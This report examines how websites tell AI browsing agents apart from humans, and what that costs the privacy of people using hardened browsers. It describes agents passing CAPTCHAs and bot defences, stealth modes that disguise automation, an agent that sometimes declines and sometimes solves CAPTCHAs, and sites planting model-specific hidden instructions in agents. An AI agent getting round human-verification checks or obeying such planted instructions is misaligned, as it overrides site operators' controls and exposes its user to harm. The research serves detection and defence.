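# User privacy and telling AI agents apart from humans online

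## What do websites want to know about visitors, and what do privacy tools hide?

Bot detection means telling a website's automated visitors apart from people. Site operators use it to keep out spam, stop attackers from trying stolen passwords in bulk, slow the mass copying of prices and articles, and make sure people are looking at the advertisements. They rely mostly on traces that every browser leaves, such as its network address, its settings and the way its user moves the mouse. Advertisers use the same traces to follow people from site to site, so browser makers and privacy services have spent years hiding them. As a result, people who hide these traces well look like bots to many detection systems.

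AI agents have made the problem harder. An *AI agent* is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on websites, usually for a person, such as finding a flight, filling in the form and paying. Many agents use an ordinary browser and so leave its usual traces. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in June 2026 that sites may want to admit an agent working for one customer and refuse agents engaged in mass abuse, but have no effective way to tell them apart and so block both. It remains unsettled, both technically and as policy, whether sites could recognise agents, or do without recognising them, while human visitors stay anonymous.

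### What a site learns from one visit

When someone opens a ticket seller's page, their browser has to send its IP address, the number the server sends its reply to. The seller can use the address to infer the visitor's rough location and who owns the network, such as a home internet provider or a data centre. It can also look up whether the address has been linked to trouble before.

The TLS handshake, which sets up encryption, comes next. The client starts it by sending an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods and protocol versions it supports. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, explain that the content and order of that list depend on the client's software, so a script that calls itself Chrome often sends a different list from the real Chrome. The browser then sends HTTP headers, which are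 lines of text sent with each request that give the browser's name and version, the user's preferred languages and any cookies. A script can copy these headers because the client writes them itself.

Once the page loads, its JavaScript can read the screen resolution, installed fonts, time zone, plugins and much else. Together, these browser and device attributes form a *browser fingerprint*, which can single out a visitor without cookies. The code can also record what the visitor does. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured the gaps between keystrokes, how long each key was held, mouse paths and scrolling rhythm. Such patterns make up a *behavioural fingerprint*.

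Websites can use all of this information for both defence and tracking. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that blocks any IP address making ten times as many requests as the others. The address may belong to a VPN, which passes many customers' traffic through shared servers, so the site might raise its limit for that address from, say, ten requests a second to a hundred. To do this, it has to find out more about who is behind the address, and that information is also useful for personalised advertising. A browser's list of fonts has both uses too. A browser that reports running on a Mac but has the fonts of a Linux server is probably automated. A tracker can use the list to recognise a returning laptop, even after the owner has deleted every cookie.

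Each privacy tool hides some of this information. A VPN replaces the user's IP address with a shared one. A private window deletes its cookies when it closes. *Anti-fingerprinting* measures in browsers block, standardise or randomise the values that JavaScript reads. According to Mozilla, people who use these tools meet registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from machines). Mozilla says many sites now also ask visitors to give an email address, log in through another company's account or turn off their VPN. Complying with these demands restores the cross-site tracking that the tools are meant to prevent.

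### Four questions inside the word "bot"

A site operator who asks whether a visitor is a bot may want to know whether the visitor is automated, who operates it, whether it is one visitor or a thousand, or whether it is abusive. One of these answers can change while the others stay the same. For example, Ana can buy a concert seat herself, or she can tell an agent in her browser to buy it with her account and card. The seller gets the same money from the same customer for the same seat either way, but the visitor is automated only in the second case.

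| Who is buying | Automated? | Operated by | One or many? | Abusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by hand | No | Ana | One | No |
| Ana's agent | Yes | Ana | One | No |
| A reseller's program in 1,000 browsers | Yes | The reseller | One posing as 1,000 | Yes |
| Fifty people hired by the reseller | No | The reseller | One posing as 50 | Yes |

The hired buyers resemble the real workers in the CAPTCHA farms that Fayolle and colleagues describe, who are poorly paid to solve puzzles for bots. A test that perfectly identified humans would let all of these workers through and block Ana's agent. Behaviour on the page doesn't settle whether a visitor is legitimate either. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from a firm that sells bot detection, points out that an agent moving quickly through products to the checkout may be a shopping assistant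 or a fraud operation.

How much it matters whether a visitor is automated depends on what the site is protecting. Mozilla argues that bots do harm because they operate beyond human scale, and that a site that could cap each visitor's requests would not need to know who or what the visitor was. This argument works for password guessing and bulk ticket buying but not so well for advertising, because advertisers pay for human attention, which an agent doesn't provide however few requests it makes. Cloudflare has argued both sides within a few months. Its April post calls the contrast between humans and bots misleading. In July 2026, two of its staff, Lee and Becker, announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September new customers' pages with advertisements would block agents and training crawlers by default, because the company treats human attention as the goal of those pages.

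### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

AI companies send several kinds of software to websites, and only some of it resembles a human visitor. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect pages in bulk to train models. Related crawlers build the indexes for AI search engines. Fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, retrieve a page when someone asks a chatbot a question that needs it. Crawlers and fetchers commonly download the raw HTML, the text file that describes a page, without running the page's JavaScript. Those from large companies usually include their names in the request headers.

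An agent that drives a browser works in a loop. It passes the page to a language model as a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or both. The model chooses an action, such as clicking or typing, and automation software carries it out in the browser. The changed page then goes back to the model. The site gets a visit that loads the full page, runs its JavaScript and fills in forms.

What a site receives depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs. A *cloud agent* runs in a browser on its operator's servers, so its requests normally come from the operator's network, many customers' tasks may come from similar machines, and the operator can sign the requests. A *local agent* runs in a browser on the user's own machine, either as an extension (Claude for Chrome) or as a browser with an agent built in (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas). Its requests go out through the user's home connection.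 Wang and colleagues note that many agents use browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and send Chromium's generic name in their headers, so address and headers together cannot distinguish a local agent from its owner. How well fingerprints and behaviour can distinguish them has to be measured, and will depend on how humanlike future agents become.

### How much of the traffic is automated

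Published estimates of bots' share of web traffic range from about a third to well over half, and much of the difference comes from what each source counts. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Cloudflare's figure that bots made 57.5% of requests for webpages in June 2026. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026), which also draws on Cloudflare's data, gives 35.49% of all web requests for the third quarter. These figures are compatible because a person's browser requests a page's HTML and then its images, scripts and style sheets, while a simple scraper often downloads only the HTML, so counting HTML requests alone raises the bots' share. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before, but its summary doesn't state what was counted.

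AI accounts for only part of automated web traffic. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* found that AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. Googlebot, which is counted separately because it gathers pages for both search and AI training, made 4.5%. Training is the most common declared purpose of crawler requests, accounting for 52% of them in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

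Agents that drive browsers make up a small share of web visitors. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were agents and 44% were other bots. Excluding those bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. The count covers only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, which leaves out most crawlers and fetchers. The sample is a few dozen customers of a two-month-old detection service, and it leans towards sites that already had trouble with bots. But Packer has a commercial reason to find more agents, and a rough check also suggests that their share is small. Microsoft's analytics tool Clarity had recorded 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites, or about 23 per site. If the average site had 10,000 sessions a month, agents made up roughly 0.25% of them; if it had 50,000, about 0.05%. Neither count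 includes agents that pass for people.

AI agent traffic is growing quickly from a very small base. HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise during 2025, but agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic that December. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, as measured by the detection firm DataDome. Most of this traffic comes from two companies. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of agent requests in HUMAN's October figures, and that Meta's Muse alone sent 59%.

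Statistics on agent traffic define "agent" in different ways. Cloudflare's "Agent" category includes both fetchers and software that drives a browser, whereas HUMAN Security classifies tools that fetch live information for chatbots as "AI scrapers". Weiss and colleagues write that agent traffic has crossed a historic threshold, but their figure of more than 50% covers all non-human traffic.

### Anonymity, measured in bits

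Two concepts help describe how much privacy a detection method takes away from users. An *anonymity set* is a group of users whom an observer can't tell apart. If 5,000 people send a site exactly the same signals, each of them has an anonymity set of 5,000. *Unlinkability* means that nobody can tie two visits to the same user. The term also applies to a *token*, a signed object that a browser shows once to prove that it passed some check. A token is unlinkable if nobody can connect its issue with its later use. People need both protections. If an observer can link a person's visits, each visit adds a fact, such as their town, language or an unusual hobby, and shrinks even an anonymity set of a million. Cloudflare cautions that even when tokens are unlinkable, IP addresses, cookies, account details and timing can still connect a user's visits.

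Identifying information can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory. If a fraction p of people share an attribute, learning that a visitor has it yields log₂(1/p) bits, and each bit halves the anonymity set, the group of people the visitor could be. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and log₂ of 8.3 billion is just under 33, so 33 bits are enough to single out one person.

Bits of identifying information add up quickly. If one person in 1,000 has a visitor's browser configuration, one in 20 lives in their time zone and one in 50 uses their window size, and the three are independent, then the combination fits one person in a million. That is about 20 bits, and it leaves 8,300 candidates worldwide. Real attributes overlap, so adding their bits overstates the total. A home IP address shared by four people gives about 31 bits, while the address of a VPN server with 10,000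 users gives fewer than 20, which is why hiding the address improves privacy so much.

Learning whether a visitor is automated gives a website at most one bit of information on average, and it gives the full bit when half of all visitors are automated. In Packer's sample, where bots made up 44% of visitors, the average is 0.99 bits.

But an average can greatly understate how much a signal reveals about people in the minority. Suppose 1% of visitors hold a certain token. A visitor without it reveals about 0.01 bits, while a visitor who shows it reveals log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. On a site with 10,000 visitors a day, showing the token narrows the holder down to one of 100 people. An honest "I am an agent" label has the same effect. At Packer's rate of one visitor in 500, it reveals about nine bits and leaves the agent's user among 20 people on that site.

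Several tokens can reveal more about a visitor than one. Mozilla warns that a token from a particular issuer shows that the user met that issuer's conditions, and may show that the user has visited its site. A website that could test for tokens from many issuers would have a new way to fingerprint visitors. If half of all visitors used each of ten issuers, the site could in the worst case sort people into 1,024 groups, or about ten people per group on a site with 10,000 visitors. Mozilla therefore says it wants a site to learn close to a single bit, namely whether the visitor is below the site's limit on requests.

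Present methods collect far more information than they need to tell agents from humans. Wang and colleagues sorted visitors into eight classes, seven agents and "human", a result that carries at most three bits of information on average. To do this, they drew 418 features from each visitor's browser and another 50 from the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Trackers combine browser features like these into a nearly unique identifier, and a commercial site that gathers them to look for bots also has them for its human visitors.

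## How well can websites detect AI agents today?

Detectors that researchers built in 2026 distinguished AI agents from people almost without error. The free defences that any website can install did much worse, and some agents got past all of them. The tests included too few people (56 students in one, 30 volunteers in another) to show how often a detector would mistake an ordinary visitor for an agent.

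In most tests, researchers set up a website that nobody would find by accident, send agents and people there with the same tasks, and record what each browser reveals. They use some of the records to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort visits, and score it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of visits it labels correctly. Many studies instead report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is, for example, the share of visits labelled "Claude" that really were Claude, and recall is the share of real Claude visits that the classifier found. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), usually averaged over all the labels, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

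### Free defences let most agents in

Fayolle and colleagues tested twelve tools on ten copies of a small website in January and February 2026. Three of the tools were scrapers, which download pages without a browser. Another three were automation frameworks, which run a real browser from a fixed script, and the other six were AI agents. One copy of the website had no protection, and each of the others had a different defence or combination of defences. To succeed, most tools had to fill in a short form and return a code that changed each time the page loaded. The table shows how many tools of each type got through. An agent counted if it succeeded at least once in its ordinary mode.

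| Defence | Scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | AI agents (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Blocking the names of known bots | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background score | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Anubis, a calculation the browser must complete | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's background check | 0 | 0 | 5 |
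| Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, name blocking, Turnstile and both Cloudflare tools | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Two local agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed all nine defences, though Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested. Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode let in scrapers that identified themselves by name. The researchers concluded from their logs that it blocks only traffic from known data centres. They ran their tests from a university network, so a scraper run from a data centre might have been blocked.

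Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free tools on a different set of agents and got a similar result. With AI Crawl Control and Block AI Bots both switched on, six of seven agents completed every task. Cloudflare blocked the seventh, Manus, a cloud agent owned by Meta. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised the name it declared. Cloudflare also blocked some requests labelled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the companies' servers, and the agents in the local browsers continued their tasks. Neither team tested a paid bot-management service.

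### What CAPTCHAs still achieve

Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining CAPTCHA* that CAPTCHAs were originally meant to make it expensive to register accounts or copy pages by the thousand. The puzzles were supposed to be easy for people and expensive for software to solve, but Rijo writes that software now passes them faster than people do.

Many sites now score visitors in the background instead of showing them puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, uses cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour, which makes it a form of fingerprinting. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, reCAPTCHA let through all three scripted browsers because their settings were close enough to those of an ordinary browser.

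The Prosopo CAPTCHA was the most effective single defence, stopping every scraper and scripted browser and three of the six agents. Browser Use, an open-source agent, found the right button but failed to click it. Skyvern repeatedly reloaded the page or went to Prosopo's own website to try to open an account. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the puzzle in 20 attempts, citing safety rules against getting around human checks, but solved it in others. Sites can't rely on such refusals because they depend on each agent developer's policy.

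Even strong models still get stuck on some puzzles. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports one such case from a security report that Anthropic published in September 2026. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of it, in which a Claude model had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. The model was powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it, but it went back and forth over the same images until the challenge expired. This is a single transcript, and three agents using older models solved Prosopo, so it mainly shows that performance on these puzzles is uneven.

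CAPTCHAs therefore still filter out simple automation and slow down some agents, but solving one is no longer good evidence that a person is present. Anubis is similarly useful against bulk automation. It makes each visitor's browser do some arithmetic before the page loads, which adds up to a lot of computation for someone requesting millions of pages but is trivial for an agent buying a ticket. Fayolle and colleagues note that agents are expensive to run because each step needs a call to a language model. That cost limits mass abuse for now, though they expect it to fall.

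### Why local agents are harder to detect

Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer of data, separately and in combination, to see which signals distinguish the tools. They kept 1,383 of 1,449 visits and left out the scrapers at this stage. Accuracy was 0.596 with IP data alone, 0.454 with the TLS handshake alone and 0.806 with the two together. Browser attributes alone gave 0.931, and all layers combined gave 0.993.

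The classifier identified every cloud agent perfectly when it used IP and TLS data together, and nearly all its remaining errors came from confusing tools that ran on the researchers' own machines with one another. A cloud agent's operator typically runs many copies of one machine, often with an unusual configuration. ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and its TLS handshake matched no other tool's. Wang and colleagues also found the 13 cores, along with a font list containing only Calibri. Manus almost always ran on Linux with no fonts installed and its clock set to universal time.

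A local agent has none of these peculiarities because it uses its owner's computer. With Claude for Chrome, the site receives the TLS handshake of the owner's copy of Chrome, the owner's fonts and sometimes their cookies. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, scripted bots and agents on a test shop and found that ordinary Chrome had the same network fingerprint as several automated set-ups.

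The IP address isn't a dependable sign of a cloud agent either. Skyvern and Browser Use's cloud service each sent their visits through home internet connections on more than 30 networks. A reputation service classed only 1–2% of those addresses as belonging to data centres, compared with 88% of ChatGPT Agent's.

Network data often describes the machine and reveals little about the agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. The agents fell into two groups based on the order in which they offered encryption methods, probably according to whether the host machine had hardware for one of those methods. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same at this level. A classifier using TLS data had an overall accuracy of 0.767 but didn't identify any Gemini visits correctly (an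 F1 of zero).

### Why two studies disagree about browser fingerprints

Browser attributes worked well for Fayolle and colleagues, with an accuracy of 0.931, but Wang and colleagues got an F1 of only 0.82 and concluded that browser fingerprints were not enough. Some gap is expected because the two figures are different measures and cover different sets of tools. The rest seems to come from which agents each team tested and what data it recorded.

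In Wang and colleagues' data, the errors come from three local agents: Claude, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas. All three had the same fingerprint on the same Mac, and the classifier labelled it Atlas because Atlas had produced it most often in training. Fayolle and colleagues also ran several agents on the same computers, but they collected attributes that depend more on how the software controls the browser, including window dimensions, the status of permissions such as notifications, and a flag that browsers set when a script is controlling them. They also tested scripted browsers, which are easy to recognise from that flag.

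Neither score shows whether a browser fingerprint can distinguish an agent from a person. No agent in Wang and colleagues' study shared a fingerprint with a student, but the agents ran on the researchers' machines and the students used their own. The classifier may have learned to tell the computers apart instead, and Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people could share fingerprints in practice. Fayolle and colleagues avoided this problem by having people and local agents use the same two Linux machines. But their human data consists of 40 visits that they made themselves, so incidental habits, such as how large they kept their windows, could have helped the classifier.

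Some agents have a "stealth" mode that changes what the browser reports to hide signs of automation. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, this often backfired. The crawler Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode, because the altered values didn't match the rest of the browser. Browser Use's cloud service passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's bot tools without stealth mode but failed them with it on, when its traffic came from data-centre addresses with poor reputations. Stealth mode did sometimes help, as when Crawl4AI used it to get past Cloudflare tools that had stopped its ordinary mode. Detectors that look for inconsistent values can also flag people whose privacy browsers alter what they report.

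### How agents type, scroll and click

An agent that shares its owner's browser still operates it differently from its owner. In Wang and colleagues' study, seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and replied to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 runs, and the students supplied 546 records in total. The study's classifier had an F1 of 0.999 with behavioural data alone and made no errors when it also had the browser fingerprint.

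Typing was one of the strongest signals. Three of the agents (ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet) pasted text into fields. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Claude normally filled in a field without pressing any keys, but typed when the instructions told it to. The agents that did use keys were much faster than people:

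| Visitor | Average gap between keys | Average time a key was held |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

The students also typed far less regularly than the agents. The gaps between their keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with at most one millisecond for any agent. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one.

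Pointer movement distinguished agents from people just as clearly. A person's mouse sends the page a stream of positions along a curved path, but the agents jumped straight to the target and clicked. Agents also scrolled in sudden steps. Some went directly to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they were reading the page's underlying structure. Others moved down in short bursts, which is consistent with examining one screenshot at a time.

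Kang and colleagues also got perfect accuracy from behaviour, including for the three agents whose network data they could hardly tell apart. But detectors need a category for agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested four classifiers that could choose only "human" or "bot", and three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of agents as human. The fourth caught every agent, but it relied on coincidental signs such as missing scroll events. Adding "agent" as a third choice closed the gap.

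Detecting agents from behaviour also takes time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score from behaviour alone, and most agents had finished the task by then. Adding the browser fingerprint cut this to about one minute. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier had an F1 above 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests, which is far better than guessing among so many labels but too unreliable to use for blocking visitors.

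A site may even be able to tell which language model an agent runs on. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon and recorded their clicks, scrolls and pauses. Their classifiers identified individual models with an F1 score of up to 0.96. The most useful clue was timing, such as how long a model waited before acting and how much its pauses varied. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that shows the page to the model and carries out its actions. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both brought the average F1 back up to between 0.74 and 0.81.

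### Why these signs may not last

Most of these habits come from the automation software and could change with an update. Browser Use's typing speed, for instance, is a setting in its source code. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agents were trying to look human. Developers have had little reason to make them do so, since pasting text is faster than typing it, but they will have one if enough sites begin to block agents for pasting.

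Crude disguises have not worked well so far. *Proof-of-Agentness* included bots that posed as people by using the computer's native mouse and keyboard input, and none of its four classifiers mistook a bot for a person. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier got much worse, but it recovered most of its performance when they retrained it on delayed sessions. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked. Giving every model the same fixed browsing procedure also made the classifier worse until they retrained it. On one shopping task, its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

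Retraining only works if the site has labelled recordings of the agent's new behaviour, and it must collect new ones after each significant update to the agent. None of these experiments included an agent built to imitate human movement closely. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not identify an agent that perfectly reproduced a person's behaviour and network traffic. They expect such imitation to require substantial resources, but left testing this to future work.

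### What the near-perfect scores rest on

Tests on small numbers of people cannot rule out a damaging rate of false positives. If a detector makes no mistakes on n people, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Kang and colleagues' results on 30 volunteers are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, and the results in *Proof-of-Agentness*, which had 24 human visits in its test data, are compatible with a rate of about 12%. The bound for Wang and colleagues is harder to work out because their classifier had probably been trained on records from most of the students it was tested on. Each student did the tasks several times, and the records were split 80–20 between training and testing.

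Even a small error rate matters when agents are rare. Packer's count implies roughly one agent for every 300 visitors, excluding other bots. Suppose a site has 300,000 such visitors, of whom 1,000 are agents, and its detector catches every agent but also flags 1% of the people. It will wrongly flag 2,990 people, so about three out of four flagged visitors will be human. For at least half of the flagged visitors to be agents, the error rate would have to be below about 0.33%, and ruling out a higher rate would take a test on some 900 people without a single mistake.

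The classifiers also faced an easier problem than a real website would. Most of them chose from a fixed list of agents, all of which they had seen in training. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested what happens when a model is missing from the list, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, and most were above 0.6. Performance also dropped on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. With browser fingerprints included, it never fell below 0.93.

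Some of the clues were products of the experiments. In Kang and colleagues' test, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened. This pattern would help the classifier a great deal on the test site but very little on a real shop. Four of the agents also named "HeadlessChrome", a version of Chrome that runs without a window, in the headers of at least 93% of their requests. A detector can catch these agents by reading that label, but it is easy to remove.

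The people in these studies were not very varied either. Wang and colleagues recruited undergraduates, Fayolle and colleagues served as their own participants, and Kang and colleagues had every volunteer use the same laptop. None of the three papers reports including anyone who used a hardened browser, a screen reader or another assistive tool. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded no people.

These omissions matter because the detectors treat certain ways of using a computer as signs of automation. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer, a password manager fills in fields without keystrokes, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. On a phone, there is no pointer movement between taps. A classifier built without data from such visitors might still label them correctly, but the published scores are not evidence that it would.

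### The privacy price

A site that detects agents by their behaviour has to record every visitor for a minute or more, on pages where people may be writing private messages or entering their address. The timing data doesn't need to include which keys a person pressed, but visitors have no easy way to check what a site's code collects or how long the site keeps the data.

The browsers of the 56 students in Wang and colleagues' study produced 57 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 12.5% of the records. The fingerprints were based on 418 browser features. Each possible value of a setting such as the time zone counts as its own feature, so these represent fewer than 418 separate facts, but they were clearly enough to single out many of the students.

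Typing rhythm and mouse movement have long been used to recognise individuals. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues, who followed 150,000 users over two years and found that a person loses 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session. The best results came from combining behaviour with browser fingerprints, the same combination that made agent detection most reliable. It identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 of 0.869. The research covered browsing habits more broadly, so it doesn't show how much one shop could learn from typing alone.

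Collecting less data would make detection less reliable. A site could stop fingerprinting browsers and track only behaviour, but it would have to watch visitors for longer, and its detector would be less accurate on tasks missing from the training data. Sites could avoid collecting this data from humans by asking agents to sign their requests, but signing is voluntary, and several of the agents Wang and colleagues tested don't do it.

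Detection could also harm people who use agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could identify the model behind an agent and show the agent hidden instructions known to work on that model, or pages designed to make it run up a large bill for its user. The site could show everyone else a normal page, so an auditor using a different model would see nothing wrong.

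## Why do privacy-protecting browsers get mistaken for bots?

Detectors mistake privacy-protecting browsers for bots because these browsers and bots both alter the values that detectors read. For example, a person may hide the name of their graphics card to avoid tracking, while a bot may leave it out because it runs on a server without a graphics card. The website receives the same blank value in both cases. Small tests and user reports suggest that some detection services flag nearly every visit from certain privacy browsers, while others flag none.

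### Three ways to resist fingerprinting

To follow someone by fingerprint, a tracker needs a set of values rare enough to single out one browser and stable enough to recognise it later. Anti-fingerprinting measures make these values less rare or less stable, or reduce their number.

Tor Browser gives all its users the same values wherever it can. For example, it sets everyone's time zone to UTC and rounds window sizes so that many people share each one. *The Effectiveness of Privacy Enhancing Technologies against Fingerprinting* (2018) examined 15 tools and found that Tor Browser's fingerprints revealed less than three bits of information. Tor Browser left one tested attribute unmasked, while every other tool left at least 12.

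Firefox users can get much of the same protection from a setting called resistFingerprinting, which is off by default. LibreWolf, a privacy-focused version of Firefox, turns it on for everyone. Castle, which sells bot detection, compared LibreWolf with ordinary Firefox on one computer in France. LibreWolf reported a lower screen resolution, a different colour depth and a different number of processor cores. It also reported Iceland's time zone, which matches UTC, and gave no details of the graphics card.

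Brave varies some of the values it reports to websites. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists six attributes that Brave alters: audio, canvas, plugins, memory, processor cores and screen resolution. Canvas fingerprinting has the browser draw a hidden image, which varies slightly with hardware and software. Brave adds noise to the image, so a tracker that sees different images on two sites can't use them to link the visits. For memory, Brave picks a plausible size to report, such as four or eight gigabytes.

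Safari exposes fewer attributes. It doesn't report the device's memory, lists only the operating system's built-in fonts, and gives a generic name for the graphics processor. Two people with the same model of iPhone therefore look much alike to websites. Browsers also combine these strategies. For instance, Firefox's resistFingerprinting and Safari's private windows both randomise canvas images.

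IP addresses need separate protection, which Tor, VPNs and Apple's Private Relay provide by having users share addresses. Private Relay, which works in Safari, splits the connection between two companies so that neither sees both the user's address and the site. Mobile carriers often put many subscribers behind one public address because addresses are scarce, so phone users may share an address without choosing to.

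### How a detector reads a hardened browser

Bot detectors look for browser values that are missing, rare or inconsistent with one another. For *FP-CRAWLERS* (2020), Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites in December 2018 and found 291 that blocked crawlers, 93 of them using browser fingerprinting. They then analyzed scripts from the four companies behind most of this fingerprinting.

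The scripts first looked for direct signs of automation, such as the browser's automation flag. They then checked whether the browser had identified itself correctly. One script converted the built-in function eval to text and counted the characters. The count is 33 in Chrome and 37 in Firefox and Safari, so a browser that identifies itself as Chrome but returns 37 is misreporting its identity. Researchers had previously used inconsistencies like this to expose anti-fingerprinting tools, so it isn't surprising that a bot detector that relies on them also flags those tools.

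The table shows how ordinary privacy measures can fail such tests.

| What the site sees | What caused it | Why it looks like a bot |
|---|---|---|
| No data from the detection script | An ad blocker stopped the script | Simple bots don't run JavaScript |
| No graphics card details | LibreWolf turned off the feature that reveals them | Many bots leave this value empty |
| A canvas image that no other visitor has | Brave added noise to it | Some bots invent a new image for each visit |
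| A UTC clock and a German IP address | Tor Browser set the clock, and the last relay is in Germany | A bot may be using a proxy in another country |
| One cookie, with four processor cores and later eight | Brave changed the number | A bot may be posing as several devices |
| A browser that calls itself Firefox but lacks some of its features | The browser is a modified version of Firefox | A bot may be giving a false name |
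| Heavy traffic from one IP address | A VPN or mobile carrier shares it among customers | One operator may be sending all of it |

A single oddity rarely decides whether a browser is flagged as a bot. Castle explains that detectors combine many signals, so a LibreWolf user with an unusual screen size, a clock set to Icelandic time and no graphics card may fail where someone with only one of these would pass. Site owners can also add blunter rules. Castle's example is blocking any session that uses more than two IP addresses in five minutes, which can catch people on mobile networks or Private Relay. Castle doesn't estimate how many people such rules affect.

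Machine learning can entrench these mistakes. If a detector wrongly labels VPN users as bots and its developers train the next version on those labels, the new version learns to make the same mistake.

A privacy-protecting browser is somewhat less likely to be mistaken for a bot if many people use it. Safari leaves out a lot of information, but so many people use it that detectors can learn which gaps to expect. Tor Browser has far fewer users, and the uniform values that make them hard to tell apart also make it easy to see that someone is using Tor.

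### Why sites distrust altered fingerprints

Fraud and scraping give websites a good reason to look for altered values. *Him of Many Faces* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) analysed 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites, including banks, airlines and shops, from the first half of 2021. Software from the security company F5 classed 42.5% of the requests as bots or fraud. Only 1.6% of the distinct fingerprints appeared in both the malicious and the legitimate traffic.

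Missing values were far more common in the malicious traffic. Graphics card details were absent from 86.2% of malicious fingerprints and 1.4% of legitimate ones, and time-zone information was absent from 64.4% of malicious fingerprints and 2.1% of legitimate ones. A missing font list was a weaker signal, since it occurred in 50.1% of malicious fingerprints but also in 11.8% of legitimate ones. This is partly because font lists take time to collect and people close the page first.

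Attackers use the same methods as privacy browsers. Most malicious requests came from simple scripts, but some attackers ran full browsers and changed what those browsers reported. Their most common technique was to block some values and randomise others, which produced 60% of the distinct malicious fingerprints. Copying an ordinary user's complete fingerprint was less common, probably because it requires a large collection of real ones.

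The study can't show how often F5's software wrongly flagged privacy browsers, because Wu and colleagues had no independent way to check its labels. If the software mislabeled a Tor user as a bot, they counted that user's fingerprint as malicious. They argue that privacy browsers were too rare to affect the results, and put Brave at less than 0.00001% of traffic, or fewer than about 3,600 of the 36 billion requests. That is far below the market share of roughly 1% that Venugopalan and colleagues cite. The count may have missed most Brave users because Brave presents itself as Chrome.

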